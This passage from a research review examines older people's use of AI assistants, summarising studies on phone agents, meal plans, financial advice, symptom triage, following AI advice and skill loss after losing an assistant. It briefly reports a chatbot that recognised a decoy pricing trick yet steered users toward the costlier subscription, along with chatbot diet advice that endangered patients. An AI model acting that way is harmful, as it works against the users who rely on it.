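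If people become dependent on assistants partly by losing human alternatives, those who use assistants should turn less to others. Experiments can test whether users check an assistant's answers and how well they perform without it, but testing this prediction requires studies that track people's contact with others over months. Those studies need to count requests for help separately from time spent together, because a daughter who no longer gets questions about menus may still come to lunch, and may enjoy it more. If socioemotional selectivity theory is right, older users will protect their closest relationships and will first lose contact with people like the pharmacist and the neighbour who used to read the post.

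## Tests of the help itself in planning, meals, money and health

The example of the woman with diabetes used a made-up figure of 70% for how often her unchecked assistant gave her good menus. Researchers have measured how often assistants actually succeed at several kinds of everyday help. The results depend on the task, the model and how people word their requests. Someone who is tired, rushed or unsure of the right terms will probably type something short and vague and take the first answer.

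### Phone agents and older people's requests

An AI agent that operates a phone could spare people the tiny buttons and deep menus that Ji and Liu's participants complained about. For *ElderBench*, a test of such agents, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people in China aged 59 to 84 what they do on their phones and what they would like an agent to do for them. The researchers offered no sample wording, so the 249 requests, which cover 20 Android apps, are in the participants' own words.

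These requests averaged 16 characters, compared with 88 in MobileWorld, an existing test for phone agents. Nearly half either left out information the agent needed or described a situation instead of giving an instruction, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it."

Zhan and colleagues tried the requests on nine systems, and the best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, completed 49.8% of them. The top score was 76% on the 130 tasks in live apps, such as the alarm clock and the weather, and 31% on the other 119, in apps for payment, messaging, maps, shopping and travel. The researchers ran those 119 tasks on recorded screens and failed any system that strayed from the routes human demonstrators had taken, so the 31% may be too low. But these are the apps where a mistake would be most expensive.

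To test how much the wording mattered, the researchers rewrote 100 of the requests as concise instructions with the same aim and gave both versions to two of the systems under identical conditions. The table shows how many tasks each system completed with each version.

| Kind of request | Tasks | AutoGLM | Qwen3-VL-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and explicit | 18 | 5 → 9 | 3 → 7 |
| Hesitant or self-correcting | 12 | 5 → 7 | 0 → 5 |
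| Describes a problem, not an action | 19 | 6 → 12 | 5 → 9 |
| Relies on words like "this" or "that" | 13 | 5 → 10 | 5 → 7 |
| Leaves out a detail | 38 | 16 → 23 | 10 → 18 |
| All | 100 | 37 → 61 | 23 → 46 |

Better wording raised both systems' success by more than 20 points. But it helped the clear requests about as much as the vague ones, so it probably did more than remove vagueness. The new wording may have named the right app or put the steps in order. With the original wording, AutoGLM did worse on clear requests (5 of 18) than on those that left out a detail (16 of 38), perhaps because the clear requests were for harder tasks.

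Vague requests fail mainly because the agent has to guess. Zhan and colleagues examined the 63 live tasks that AutoGLM failed. In 36 of them, it misread what the person wanted or tried to do something the phone or app didn't allow. In another 21, it lost track of its steps. Only two came from slips such as tapping the wrong place.

To act on the complaint about the sound, the agent has to work out that it is a request and not a question, which volume the person means (calls, ringtone or video), how far to raise it, and where to find the setting. If it got each of these right 85% of the time, it would get all four right only about 52% of the time. With the instruction "Turn the video volume up to maximum", the agent would only have to work out where to find the setting.

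A relative in the room would ask which sound she meant. The test gave each agent a single request and no chance to ask anything, so it may understate what an agent that asks questions could do. It also does not show that older people word requests worse than younger people, because test designers wrote the MobileWorld instructions and a 30-year-old talking to a phone might be just as brief.

Some errors would do more damage than failing to finish the task. AutoGLM sometimes repeated steps it had already completed, which in a shopping app could make the user pay for two orders.

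### Help with describing a problem

In *Helping the Helper*, Sharifi, Shomee and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that does ask questions. They first collected 57 questions about phones and tablets from 27 people aged 60 to 87, some directly and some through the people who usually helped them. Twenty-four of the questions left out basic facts, such as which device or app was causing trouble. Some used unusual terms, such as "power going off" for a locked phone.

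Between December 2024 and March 2025, the researchers gave 48 of the questions to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. GPT-4o asked up to three follow-up questions about each one, which the researchers answered from their records of the original conversation, and then rewrote the question. Google searches turned up a correct solution for 35% of the questions with the original wording and 69% with GPT-4o's wording.

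GPT-4o's own solutions were also correct for 69% of the questions, but 17% were wrong, compared with 8% when the researchers searched Google with the rewritten question. Asking a chatbot only to improve the question may therefore be safer than asking it for the answer, provided the user can recognise the right page among the search results. The comparison does not include the case closest to everyday use, in which someone types the original question into a chatbot and follows the reply. Newer models may need the rewriting less, as Sharifi and colleagues expect.

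The rewritten questions were also easier for human helpers to understand. When 48 younger adults with a median age of 28 saw pairs of questions, they understood 66% of the originals and 94% of the rewritten versions. However, the pairs included only the rewritten questions that experts had judged correct, about two-thirds of the total. A helper who received one of the others might confidently fix the wrong problem.

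Thirty-four older adults (median age 72) then rated solutions known to be correct. They thought they could follow 82% of them and might be able to follow another 13%. The 94.7% of solutions described as actionable in the paper's abstract includes both groups. If GPT-4o is right 69% of the time and people can follow 82% of its correct answers, they would get a solution they can use about 56% of the time. The figure would probably be lower for beginners, because participants less skilled with their devices felt less able to follow the solutions and the study included no beginners.

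### Meal plans

Meal planning requires arithmetic as well as language skills. Karakas, Calik and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Clinical Nutrition Decision Tools*, gave six versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same request in Turkish for a three-day plan of 1,800 kcal a day for people with type 2 diabetes. They analysed the menus with nutrition software and compared them with a dietitian's plan. The table shows daily averages, with carbohydrate shares calculated at 4 kcal per gram.

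| Plan | Energy (kcal) | Carbohydrate (g) | Energy from carbohydrate | Fibre (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 1,809 | 217 | 48% | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,973 | 195 | 40% | 47 |
| ChatGPT-5 Instant | 1,617 | 143 | 35% | 29 |
| ChatGPT-5 Thinking | 1,572 | 131 | 33% | 28 |
| ChatGPT-5 Auto | 1,567 | 137 | 35% | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,466 | 116 | 32% | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,413 | 119 | 34% | 32 |

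The calories are the clearest error, because the request specified them and five of the six plans fell short by 180 to 390 kcal a day. The other differences are more debatable. Karakas and colleagues call the fibre insufficient, but the guidelines they cite recommend at least 14 g per 1,000 kcal, or about 25 g here. Every plan met that or missed it by less than a gram, and the dietitian's plan had far more than the minimum. The carbohydrate shares are below the 45–60% that some guidelines recommend, but the joint American and European guideline sets no fixed share.

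Two dietitians also scored, out of 10, how accurately each chatbot stated the calories and nutrients in its menus. Claude scored 9 and 10, and no other version scored above 5. Users of the other versions therefore could not rely on the stated totals to check a plan.

Newer models have made the same kind of mistake. *An Analysis of the Nutritional Value of Diets* (Dobrowolski, 2026) examined 35-day meal plans requested in May 2026 through free accounts on ChatGPT (GPT-5.5), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Microsoft Copilot. ChatGPT's plan for 2,000 kcal a day averaged 1,711, and only one of its 35 days reached the target. Across all three chatbots and three calorie targets, the plans fell short by 284 to 546 kcal a day. The plans were for healthy people aged 19 to 30, so the results show how well chatbots meet a calorie target but not how well their plans would suit an older person.

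Cigiloglu, Efendioglu and Ozturk (2026), in *Can artificial intelligence manage malnutrition?*, tested ChatGPT-4o mini's advice about older people. In June 2025, they asked it 12 general questions about malnutrition, and three specialists in old-age medicine gave its answers an average of 26.6 points out of 30. The researchers also described three 72-year-old patients, and ChatGPT made a serious mistake about one who had diabetes and had just had surgery for a broken hip. It advised that she didn't immediately need nutritional support, but guidelines recommend nutritional drinks for all older patients with hip fractures.

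Errors matter most in strict medical diets. People on dialysis usually have to limit potassium, because too much can disturb the heartbeat. *Assessment of large language model chatbots for hemodialysis meal planning* tested four models on 50 patient profiles. All four understated the potassium in their own menus. ChatGPT's potassium figures were within 10% of the true value in only 40% of plans, and its calorie figures in 42%.

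A more recent test involved diet plans for phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder in which people need a carefully limited amount of phenylalanine, a component of protein. *Nutritional Accuracy and Clinical Applicability of Large Language Model-Generated Therapeutic Diet Plans* (2026) reports that 36 of 48 plans from ChatGPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 provided less phenylalanine than prescribed. Dietitians rated plans higher when the request gave full clinical details.

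Chatbots can also suggest foods that a person must avoid. *Large language models in clinical nutrition* describes an early test in which ChatGPT put almond milk in a nut-free diet. *Med-Diet* reports that GPT-4o suggested kelp soup, which is high in iodine, to patients with an overactive thyroid. Newer models may no longer make such mistakes, but a lower chance of error is not enough for a person with a severe allergy.

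Some results are favourable. *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents* cites a review in which most studies found ChatGPT's meal planning satisfactory, and some found it as good as or better than a dietitian's. Chatbots may be better at analysing a meal than at designing one. In *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting*, reviewers noted 30 errors by ChatGPT across 124 meals, but a third of those errors were disagreements with reference figures that may themselves have been wrong. The woman with diabetes might do better to ask a chatbot to count the carbohydrate in the dozen dishes she already cooks than to ask it for new ones.

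### What one unchecked menu could do

Suppose an older woman weighs 60 kg and asks for a meal plan of 1,800 kcal a day. That is about right for her, since Cigiloglu and colleagues cite a reference value of roughly 30 kcal per kilogram for older people. If she followed the plan from Gemini 2.5 Pro, she would get 1,466 kcal a day, or about 24 per kilogram. By the usual rule of thumb of 7,700 kcal per kilogram of body weight, the daily shortfall of 334 kcal would make her lose about 0.3 kg a week at first, and perhaps 3 kg over three months. That is 5% of her weight, enough for a doctor to check for malnutrition.

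The missing carbohydrate could hurt her sooner. Gemini's plan has 116 g of carbohydrate a day, compared with 217 g in the dietitian's. If her doctor set a fixed mealtime insulin dose for a diet like the dietitian's, she would be taking nearly twice as much as her new meals call for. Her blood sugar could drop low enough for her to faint and fall. A glucose meter might warn her in time, but the menus contain no warning about this.

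The same plan might be harmless, or even helpful, for a heavier woman whose doctor wants her to lose weight and who takes only metformin, a tablet that rarely causes low blood sugar by itself. A user who mentions only her diabetes leaves out her weight and her medicines, which determine whether the plan is dangerous. Karakas and colleagues found that none of the models asked for such details.

These studies compared menus with a professional's plan or with nutrition standards, and the researchers did not serve the meals to patients. The comparisons can't show whether a flawed plan is better than no plan. For an older woman without a dietitian, the alternative is her usual diet, which might be worse than Gemini's menus. Some advice clearly makes things worse, as it did for a man who poisoned himself with bromide after asking ChatGPT about salt.

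### Financial advice simulated over a lifetime

Ordinary requests cause fewer problems when the question is about saving. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write three prompts each and kept those of 952 people. The prompts covered three topics: their finances, how much to spend and how to invest. The descriptions of finances averaged 43 words, and about a third gave an amount in dollars. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* gives an example from someone who wanted to invest $50 and then add $25 a month.

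The researchers used these prompts to simulate 1,000 lives from age 22 to 89. For each year, the program picked a prompt written by someone similar in age, income and employment, then replaced its figures with the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2 answered, and a second model turned its answer into amounts to spend, save and invest. The program then drew that year's pay, employment and investment returns at random, and the next year started from the result.

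The advice was broadly good. A third of the real respondents owned no shares, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in savings. In the simulation, almost everyone who followed the chatbot had more than $10,000 by age 30. They held mostly diversified funds and reduced their share of stocks from about age 45, as standard theory recommends. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

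The advice was weaker when circumstances changed. After a job loss, simulated income fell by about half, and the chatbot advised people to cut their spending by about as much, even when they had savings. It also rarely told people to rebalance, which means selling some of the investments that have grown to keep the mix at the level of risk they chose.

For retired people, the main fault was too much caution. More than 98% of the recommended withdrawals were 4% of savings or less. At that rate, an 80-year-old with $300,000 would take out at most $12,000 a year, but she could spend $30,000 a year even if her savings earned nothing, because nobody in the simulation lives past 90. Real people can live longer and may have to pay for care, which is not among the simulation's yearly risks, so this caution might be sensible.

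Economists measure this kind of caution with a discount factor, the weight a person gives to next year's enjoyment compared with this year's. A factor of 0.96 means that next year counts 96% as much. Choukhmane and colleagues calculated that a person would need a factor of 1.034 to save as the chatbot advised. That person would in effect value each year's enjoyment more than the previous year's, which few people do, least of all at 80.

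The researchers then replaced the ordinary prompts with one of their own, which gave every relevant figure, stated assumptions about returns, taxes and Social Security, and told the model to act as a professional adviser. GPT-5.2 then relied less on round numbers and the 4% rule, and handled changes in income better. The implied discount factor fell to 0.99. The model still did not tell people to rebalance.

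Users' vague wording did less harm with financial questions than with the phone agents, probably because the same broad advice suits most people. A chatbot can recommend an emergency fund and a low-cost index fund without knowing much about the user, but a phone agent has to find the exact setting the user meant. Details matter more when users ask about their own pension or the tax on a withdrawal.

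The quality of the advice also varied with who wrote the prompt. Vereckey reports that following the advice given to people who had never used AI for financial guidance left them with almost $100,000 less at age 60, or about 6%. The advice given to women and to people with less financial knowledge led to about $50,000 less. When Choukhmane and colleagues added "I am a man" or a similar label to otherwise identical prompts, the label accounted for about a third of the difference between men and women in the recommended share of diversified stocks, and the rest came from differences in what men and women wrote.

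These gaps matter for less technical users, but they are smaller than the gap between following the advice and having no savings. The sample had too few people over 70 and came from a website that pays people to take part in studies, so it probably missed those least comfortable with technology. The simulation also assumes people follow the advice every year for nearly seven decades, which few would do.

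### Judging symptoms

In health, good answers from a chatbot haven't always led to good decisions. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 adults, selected to reflect the British population. Participants read scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a young man with a severe headache after a night out. They had to identify the likely problem and decide what to do, for example whether to see a GP or go to hospital. Some used a chatbot, and the others relied on their usual methods, such as an online search or their own judgement.

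The people with chatbots did no better than the others, although the same models scored well on medical tests without human users. Bean and colleagues give three reasons. People often didn't know what information the chatbot needed, small changes in a question could produce very different answers, and users struggled to tell the good advice in an answer from the bad. The first problem also appeared in older people's phone requests. It could be worse for someone with several long-standing illnesses, who has to decide which of many symptoms to mention, whereas participants in the trial had the relevant facts in front of them.

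The chatbots in the trial were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024. Newer ones still make mistakes about urgency. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 64.8% of problems that people could treat at home. The paper also cites a 2026 poll in which 41% of Americans who got health information from AI said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a professional.

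Suppose an older woman asks about 100 health worries over several years, of which 5 are emergencies and 60 need only care at home. At those error rates, ChatGPT Health would underrate two or three of the emergencies and overrate about 39 of the minor problems. After enough needless trips to the doctor, she might stop taking even its correct warnings seriously.

A test of psychiatric triage had more reassuring results. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used 112 cases, divided equally among four levels of urgency. GPT-4o chose the right level for 42.0% of them and GPT-5 for 45.5%, a difference of four cases. Both recognised all 28 of the most urgent cases, and many of their mistakes came from rating milder problems as more urgent than they were. An unnecessary appointment is usually better than a missed crisis, though it is still a burden for someone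 who has trouble getting to the clinic.

Neither of these newer tests had people ask about symptoms in their own words. The Oxford trial suggests that tests without this step can make a chatbot look more useful than it is. Only a repeat of that trial with current models would show whether they have become better at getting the missing facts from users.

### Time saved and limited capacity

The time assistants save at home is hard to measure because people rarely time their own chores. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) used web browsing records from home computers in more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. They estimate that ChatGPT made productive online tasks, such as looking up information and searching for jobs, 76% to 176% more efficient. With those gains, an hour's work would take 22 to 34 minutes.

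Blank and colleagues estimated the efficiency gain from ChatGPT without observing how long any task took. They found that households that adopted it spent far more time on leisure sites and about as much as before on productive ones, then used a model of how people divide their time to calculate the gain. To separate ChatGPT's effect from other differences between households, they compared those that already used many websites whose work ChatGPT could do with those that didn't, since the first group was more likely to adopt it.

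Leisure browsing rose to an estimated 4.5 times the previous amount, but the method may have exaggerated the increase. A typical difference in earlier browsing (one standard deviation) raised take-up of ChatGPT by only 2.5 percentage points. To estimate the effect of adoption, the method essentially divides the difference in leisure browsing by 2.5%, which multiplies it by 40. A gap of just under 4% between groups that far apart in earlier browsing would therefore produce the whole result. Blank and colleagues controlled for age, income and region, but the method would also magnify any part of the gap, however small, that something else caused.

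The estimate is also a poor guide to older people's savings. Older households were slower to adopt ChatGPT, and the data exclude phone use and offline activity. A retired man may have plenty of time but little energy, so help with a difficult form could matter more to him than saving an hour.

For a working daughter who looks after a parent, the time an agent saves depends on her total time, including checking and failed attempts. Suppose a phone task takes her 6 minutes by hand, and asking an agent and checking the result takes 2. If the agent succeeds half the time, as the best system did on older people's requests, and she does the task by hand when it fails, her average is 2 minutes plus half of 6, or 5 minutes, which saves her 1 minute. With AutoGLM's success rates before and after the requests were rewritten, the averages would be about 5.8 and 4.3 minutes. The agent would save her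 about 0.2 minutes with the original wording, and better wording would save her another 1.5.

Someone who can't do a task at all may gain more from a mediocre agent than someone who can do it gains from a good one. For a man with poor sight, an agent that works half the time does half of the tasks he would otherwise have to leave or ask someone else to do. But he can't fix its failures, and he may not be able to see that it has paid the wrong bill.

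The tests of phone agents, meal plans and financial advice didn't report separate results for people with disabilities, memory problems or caring duties, who need more direct study. Sharifi and colleagues explain that ageing can make it harder to find words and hold a problem in mind, and that mild cognitive impairment makes this worse, but caution that their results may not apply to people with significant impairments. Such people would probably give an assistant less information and find its follow-up questions more tiring. A better test would time them, and the people who care for them, on a week of their own tasks with and without an assistant, and count the mistakes that nobody caught.

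## Experiments on following AI advice and on doing without it

Bad advice from an AI assistant does harm only when people follow it, so it matters how often they do. It also matters what people can still do once the assistant is gone. Experiments can answer both questions better than surveys can, because researchers decide at random who gets an assistant. However, most participants in these experiments were well under 60, and nearly all had signed up to take part in studies online.

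### Acting on advice from one conversation

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, ran a trial of everyday personal advice, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 2,302 British adults each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight-ninths discussed a problem with their own health, career or relationships, and the rest, the control group, discussed a hobby.

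Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The control figure is high for a chat about hobbies, but GPT-4o made suggestions there too, and advice such as trying a new walking route is easy to follow. Luettgau and colleagues relied on self-reports, and warn that some people may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The 16-point gap between the groups is therefore more informative than the 75.6%.

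A slightly larger share of participants followed GPT-4o's advice when it had their personal details and questionnaire answers (77.7%) than when it did not (73.6%). Luettgau and colleagues think the effect of personalisation could be larger outside the trial, because real assistants may store months of conversations. Instructing GPT-4o to be more careful or more concrete did not reliably change how many people followed its advice.

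People in the trial showed little sign of being choosier about advice that could do serious harm, though they should be if they weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. A language model rated the main piece of advice in each conversation by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take. People followed highly rated advice in more than 60% of cases, and the researchers found no reliable difference between high and low stakes. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% followed the advice.

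Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. But following the advice may have been the right choice. A filter checked every message and replaced the 0.09% that looked harmful. If GPT-4o told someone with a serious symptom to see a doctor, a careful person would have gone. The researchers also did not assign high-stakes problems at random, so people with such problems may have differed in other ways. To find out whether people follow advice carelessly, researchers would have to give them some bad advice, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did with their mazes, and that would be hard to justify with real health problems.

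Participants aged 56 and over were slightly less likely to follow the advice than those under 36. If the estimate means about 8% lower odds for each older age band, moving up four bands would lower someone's chance of following the advice from 78% to about 72%. The true effect could be almost nothing or about twice as large. Experienced chatbot users and religious people followed the advice more often, while education and sex made no detectable difference. An older person new to chatbots might therefore be less likely than average to act on a first conversation.

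The advice did not make people feel better for long. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about a hobby, and the gap had gone by the follow-up. People who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, but so did people who followed advice about hobbies. Motivated people may be more likely both to take a suggestion and to feel better. About 6–8% of people in every group got noticeably worse on short questionnaires about depression and anxiety, so there is no sign that the personal advice caused this.

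None of this amounts to dependence. A man who walks after lunch because a chatbot suggested it might have done the same if his GP or his sister had suggested it. The trial gave participants only one conversation, at the researchers' request, and didn't measure whether they could have decided for themselves or had stopped asking other people. High rates of following advice matter for dependence because they show that people don't need much persuading to let an assistant influence what they do. If they go back every day, they could gradually stop using other ways of deciding.

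### Five days of advice

In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study of daily use (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered nothing from day to day, a second group's had summaries of earlier conversations, and a third group's had a profile based on a long questionnaire that all participants had filled in beforehand.

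Repeated use mattered more than personalisation. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot each day, rated it more competent and useful, and became more willing to act on its suggestions. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a day, or 0.6 over the study, on a scale where the average was about 4.2. By the end, people also found it more acceptable for others to look to chatbots for advice, care and friendship.

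Personalisation at first made people less willing to take advice, the opposite of the British result. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that already seems to know you can feel intrusive. But on the first day the chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember, and its users were almost as reluctant as those whose chatbot had a profile. The two personalised chatbots shared instructions for tailoring their replies, which may have put people off. The studies also measured different things. Akbulut and colleagues asked people about their willingness immediately after each conversation, while the British researchers asked weeks later what people had done.

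The most worrying result is that participants became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice in the groups whose chatbot had no personal information or only a memory. In the group with profiles, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. After five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot than asking any of these three kinds of people.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, so people don't treat it as a substitute for a human adviser, whereas one that uses the previous day's conversation seems more like a person. That doesn't explain why the group whose chatbot kept no record of earlier conversations also became less comfortable with human advisers. The topics might have contributed, since one day's session asked people to think about a relationship that often drained their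 energy, which could put anyone off asking an acquaintance for help. Every group used a chatbot, so the study can't separate the effect of the advice from that of spending a week on such questions.

The study offers only an early hint of displacement, because participants reported how comfortable they would feel and the study did not record whom they called. It found no difference between the groups in confidence in their own abilities or in how many impossible suggestions they accepted in a final test. The oldest participant was 83, but the median age was 32 and three-quarters were 40 or younger.

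### Advice on request, by default or as questions

People often get AI advice without asking for it, for example in summaries at the top of search results. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that applies psychology to public policy, tested whether the way people get advice from a large language model (LLM) changes what they choose. Its *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an experiment with 3,793 British and American adults, 39% of whom were 55 or over. One group had no AI. A second could click to ask a chatbot for help, and a third had to send it at least one message before answering, so its advice was hard to avoid. A fourth group's chatbot asked questions meant to make people reflect instead of giving them an answer.

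Participants then faced choices that often lead people astray. In one scenario, they had booked a hotel room for a club meeting when a library offered a better room for free. They should take the library's room however much they have paid for the hotel, but people who have paid more tend to stick with the hotel. In another, they were taxi drivers who had chosen the more reliable of two routes to the airport and then, by bad luck, got stuck in traffic. A third offered a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that included print. Half of the participants also saw a decoy that nobody should want, a print-only subscription at the same price as the expensive one.

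The first three rows of the table give effect sizes in percentage points, and a smaller number means people were less easily misled. The last row gives the percentage of people who finished the experiment.

| | No AI | On request | Hard to avoid | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the hotel because of money already spent | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Abandoning the better route after bad luck | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
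| Giving up the cheap subscription because of a decoy | 10 | 18 | 30 | 17 |
| Finished the experiment | 94 | 83 | 70 | 65 |

Direct advice that people could hardly avoid helped most with the hotel and the taxi route. Advice on request and reflective questions did not reliably reduce either effect. This weakens the hope that an assistant can protect people's judgement by asking questions instead of answering, although the reflective group did answer a pair of moral dilemmas more consistently.

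The same direct advice tripled the decoy's effect. When there were only two subscriptions, the chatbot tended to warn people that the expensive one was there to make them spend more, and they chose the cheap one. With the decoy added, the chatbot recognised the trick but recommended the expensive subscription anyway. A chatbot could therefore steer an older man comparing broadband packages toward the one the seller wants him to buy.

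BIT then gave everyone similar choices about gym classes and a cinema ticket without the AI. The groups no longer differed significantly. A few minutes of good advice hadn't taught people to ignore money already spent or made their choices worse.

The chatbot's replies took up to ten seconds to appear, and many people gave up (last row of the table), most often in the groups that had to use it. Those who finished were younger than those who left. BIT calculates that several of the results could shrink or even reverse if the people who left would have chosen very differently. The choices were also hypothetical, and people may be more careful with their own money.

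### Taking the assistant away

In three experiments with a different design, people did do worse right after losing an assistant. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 Americans online for sessions of 13 to 15 minutes. A randomly chosen group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 available in a side panel. GPT-5 was given each problem, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the panel without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

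Two of the experiments used fraction problems, such as (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. In the third, people read two short texts that disagreed and chose how the author of one would respond to the other. Reading and answering a letter from the pension office takes some of the same skill. Participants could skip any problem without losing money. The table gives the percentage of the final three problems that people solved or skipped.

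| Experiment | People analysed | Problems before the test | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 12 | 57 | 74 | 20 | 11 |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 11 | 71 | 77 | 10 | 7 |
| Reading | 168 | 5 | 76 | 89 | 8 | 1 |

In the reading experiment, people who had used the assistant averaged about 2.3 correct answers out of three, and those who had not averaged 2.7.

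The large gap in the first experiment is partly an artefact of how people were excluded. Liu and colleagues dropped people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to screen out anyone who couldn't do fractions, but someone who couldn't do fractions could still solve three with GPT-5's help. This removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 who had the assistant, so the two groups were no longer alike. The second experiment used a short test beforehand to decide whom to exclude, and the gap fell from 17 points to 6. The smaller gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

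How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mostly asked for answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems without it. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, but they chose how to use the assistant, and people who ask for hints may simply try harder.

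The people who used AI may have lost some ability or willingness, or they may just have missed some practice. One of the three final fraction problems was identical to one everybody had already seen, so those who had worked it out themselves had practised exactly what was tested. People who asked for answers scored 11 points lower than in the short test beforehand, but the final problems were harder. The group without AI still scored about the same on both tests, presumably because it had been practising. Much of the gap could therefore be learning that the AI users missed, which would matter a great deal to a schoolchild but less to someone who has planned her own dinners for 50 years.

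Missed practice doesn't explain the skipping as easily, especially on the reading questions, which used a skill people already had. Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers change people's sense of how long a task should take. The experiments tested people immediately, so they can't show whether the effect wears off by the next day or grows with months of use. People were also paid whether or not their answers were right, so they had little reason to persist, unlike someone who needs to know whether she must return a form by Friday.

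Longer studies give mixed results. In *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (2025), some participants could use ChatGPT for tasks such as crosswords, reading and brainstorming in eight sessions over four weeks, while others did the same tasks alone. Everyone took parts of a standard intelligence test before and after. The study found gains in efficiency but no cognitive change. This is only mildly reassuring, because the sessions totalled at most eight hours and intelligence tests measure broad abilities that are hard to shift. A person could lose a specific skill, such as estimating the carbohydrate in a meal, and still get the same score.

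The strongest evidence that lost practice has lasting effects comes from students. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million records from an American online mathematics program. Word problems are easy to paste into a chatbot, while graph problems are not. In the nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared, college students' time on word problems fell 26.9% compared with their time on graph problems. In later supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer on a word problem fell by about 25%, which would lower a score of 70% to about 64%. The researchers could not see who used a chatbot, but the time saving disappeared under supervision, which is hard to explain without chatbot use.

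Students are learning these skills for the first time, though. Most older people who delegate cooking, budgeting or letter writing learned to do it decades ago, and the experiments don't show how fast a long-established skill fades. A widower who never learned to cook is more like the students. If a chatbot tells him what to do at each step, he may eat well for years without learning much about cooking.

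### Technology and memory in later life

*A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) combined 57 studies covering 411,430 adults with an average age of 69. Those who used digital technology had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment. If 20 in 100 non-users were impaired, about 10 in 100 users would be. In studies that followed people for about six years on average, users had a 26% lower rate of cognitive decline. These associations run counter to the fear that relying on technology weakens the mind generally, an idea known as "digital dementia".

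The association held after the researchers adjusted for education, income, health and mental activity, and when they kept only the best studies. Their explanation, which they call "technological reserve", is that using devices may keep people mentally active and in touch with others, while calendars and reminders help them manage as their memory weakens.

The figures may instead reflect who takes up technology and who gives it up. People with more money, more schooling and better eyesight are more likely to use computers, and they also tend to stay mentally sharp for longer. The studies adjusted for such differences unevenly. In a later summary, *Does Use of Digital Technologies Help or Harm Cognition among Older Adults?*, Benge and Scullin (2026) count only 15 that controlled for socioeconomic status, 22 for health and 12 for social support.

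Cause and effect could also run the other way. Someone in the early stages of dementia may find online banking confusing and stop using it years before a diagnosis, and would then count as a non-user who declined. Scientific American quotes Benge himself stressing that "correlation is not causation". *Technology Activities and Cognitive Trajectories Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, an American study, tracked people as their habits changed. People who stopped shopping online lost memory for recent events faster than others, while those who started banking, shopping or refilling prescriptions online declined more slowly in orientation, which includes knowing the date. Either result could mean that technology protects the mind, or that only people whose minds were holding up took on new technology or kept using the old.

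Even if technology does protect older people, chatbots might not. The meta-analysis covers papers published from 2011 to 2024 on computers, smartphones and the internet, and very few of the participants can have used a chatbot. The effort of learning to book a train online may be what helps, and asking an assistant to book it removes most of that effort. But an assistant can also serve as a calendar or a list of reminders, which Benge and Scullin count among the possible benefits, and it may let someone with a failing memory keep managing their own appointments.

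### Trials with older people

Researchers have begun to run trials of AI and cognition in people over 60, but the AI usually gives them mental exercise rather than doing tasks for them. In *Impact of Chatbot-Based Cognitive Training on Cognitive Function and White Matter Integrity*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of chatbot training in older adults with no cognitive impairment, and also examined the connections between parts of the brain. Training makes people practise, which is close to the opposite of asking an assistant to plan a Sunday menu, so even a clear benefit would be weak evidence about the effects of delegation.

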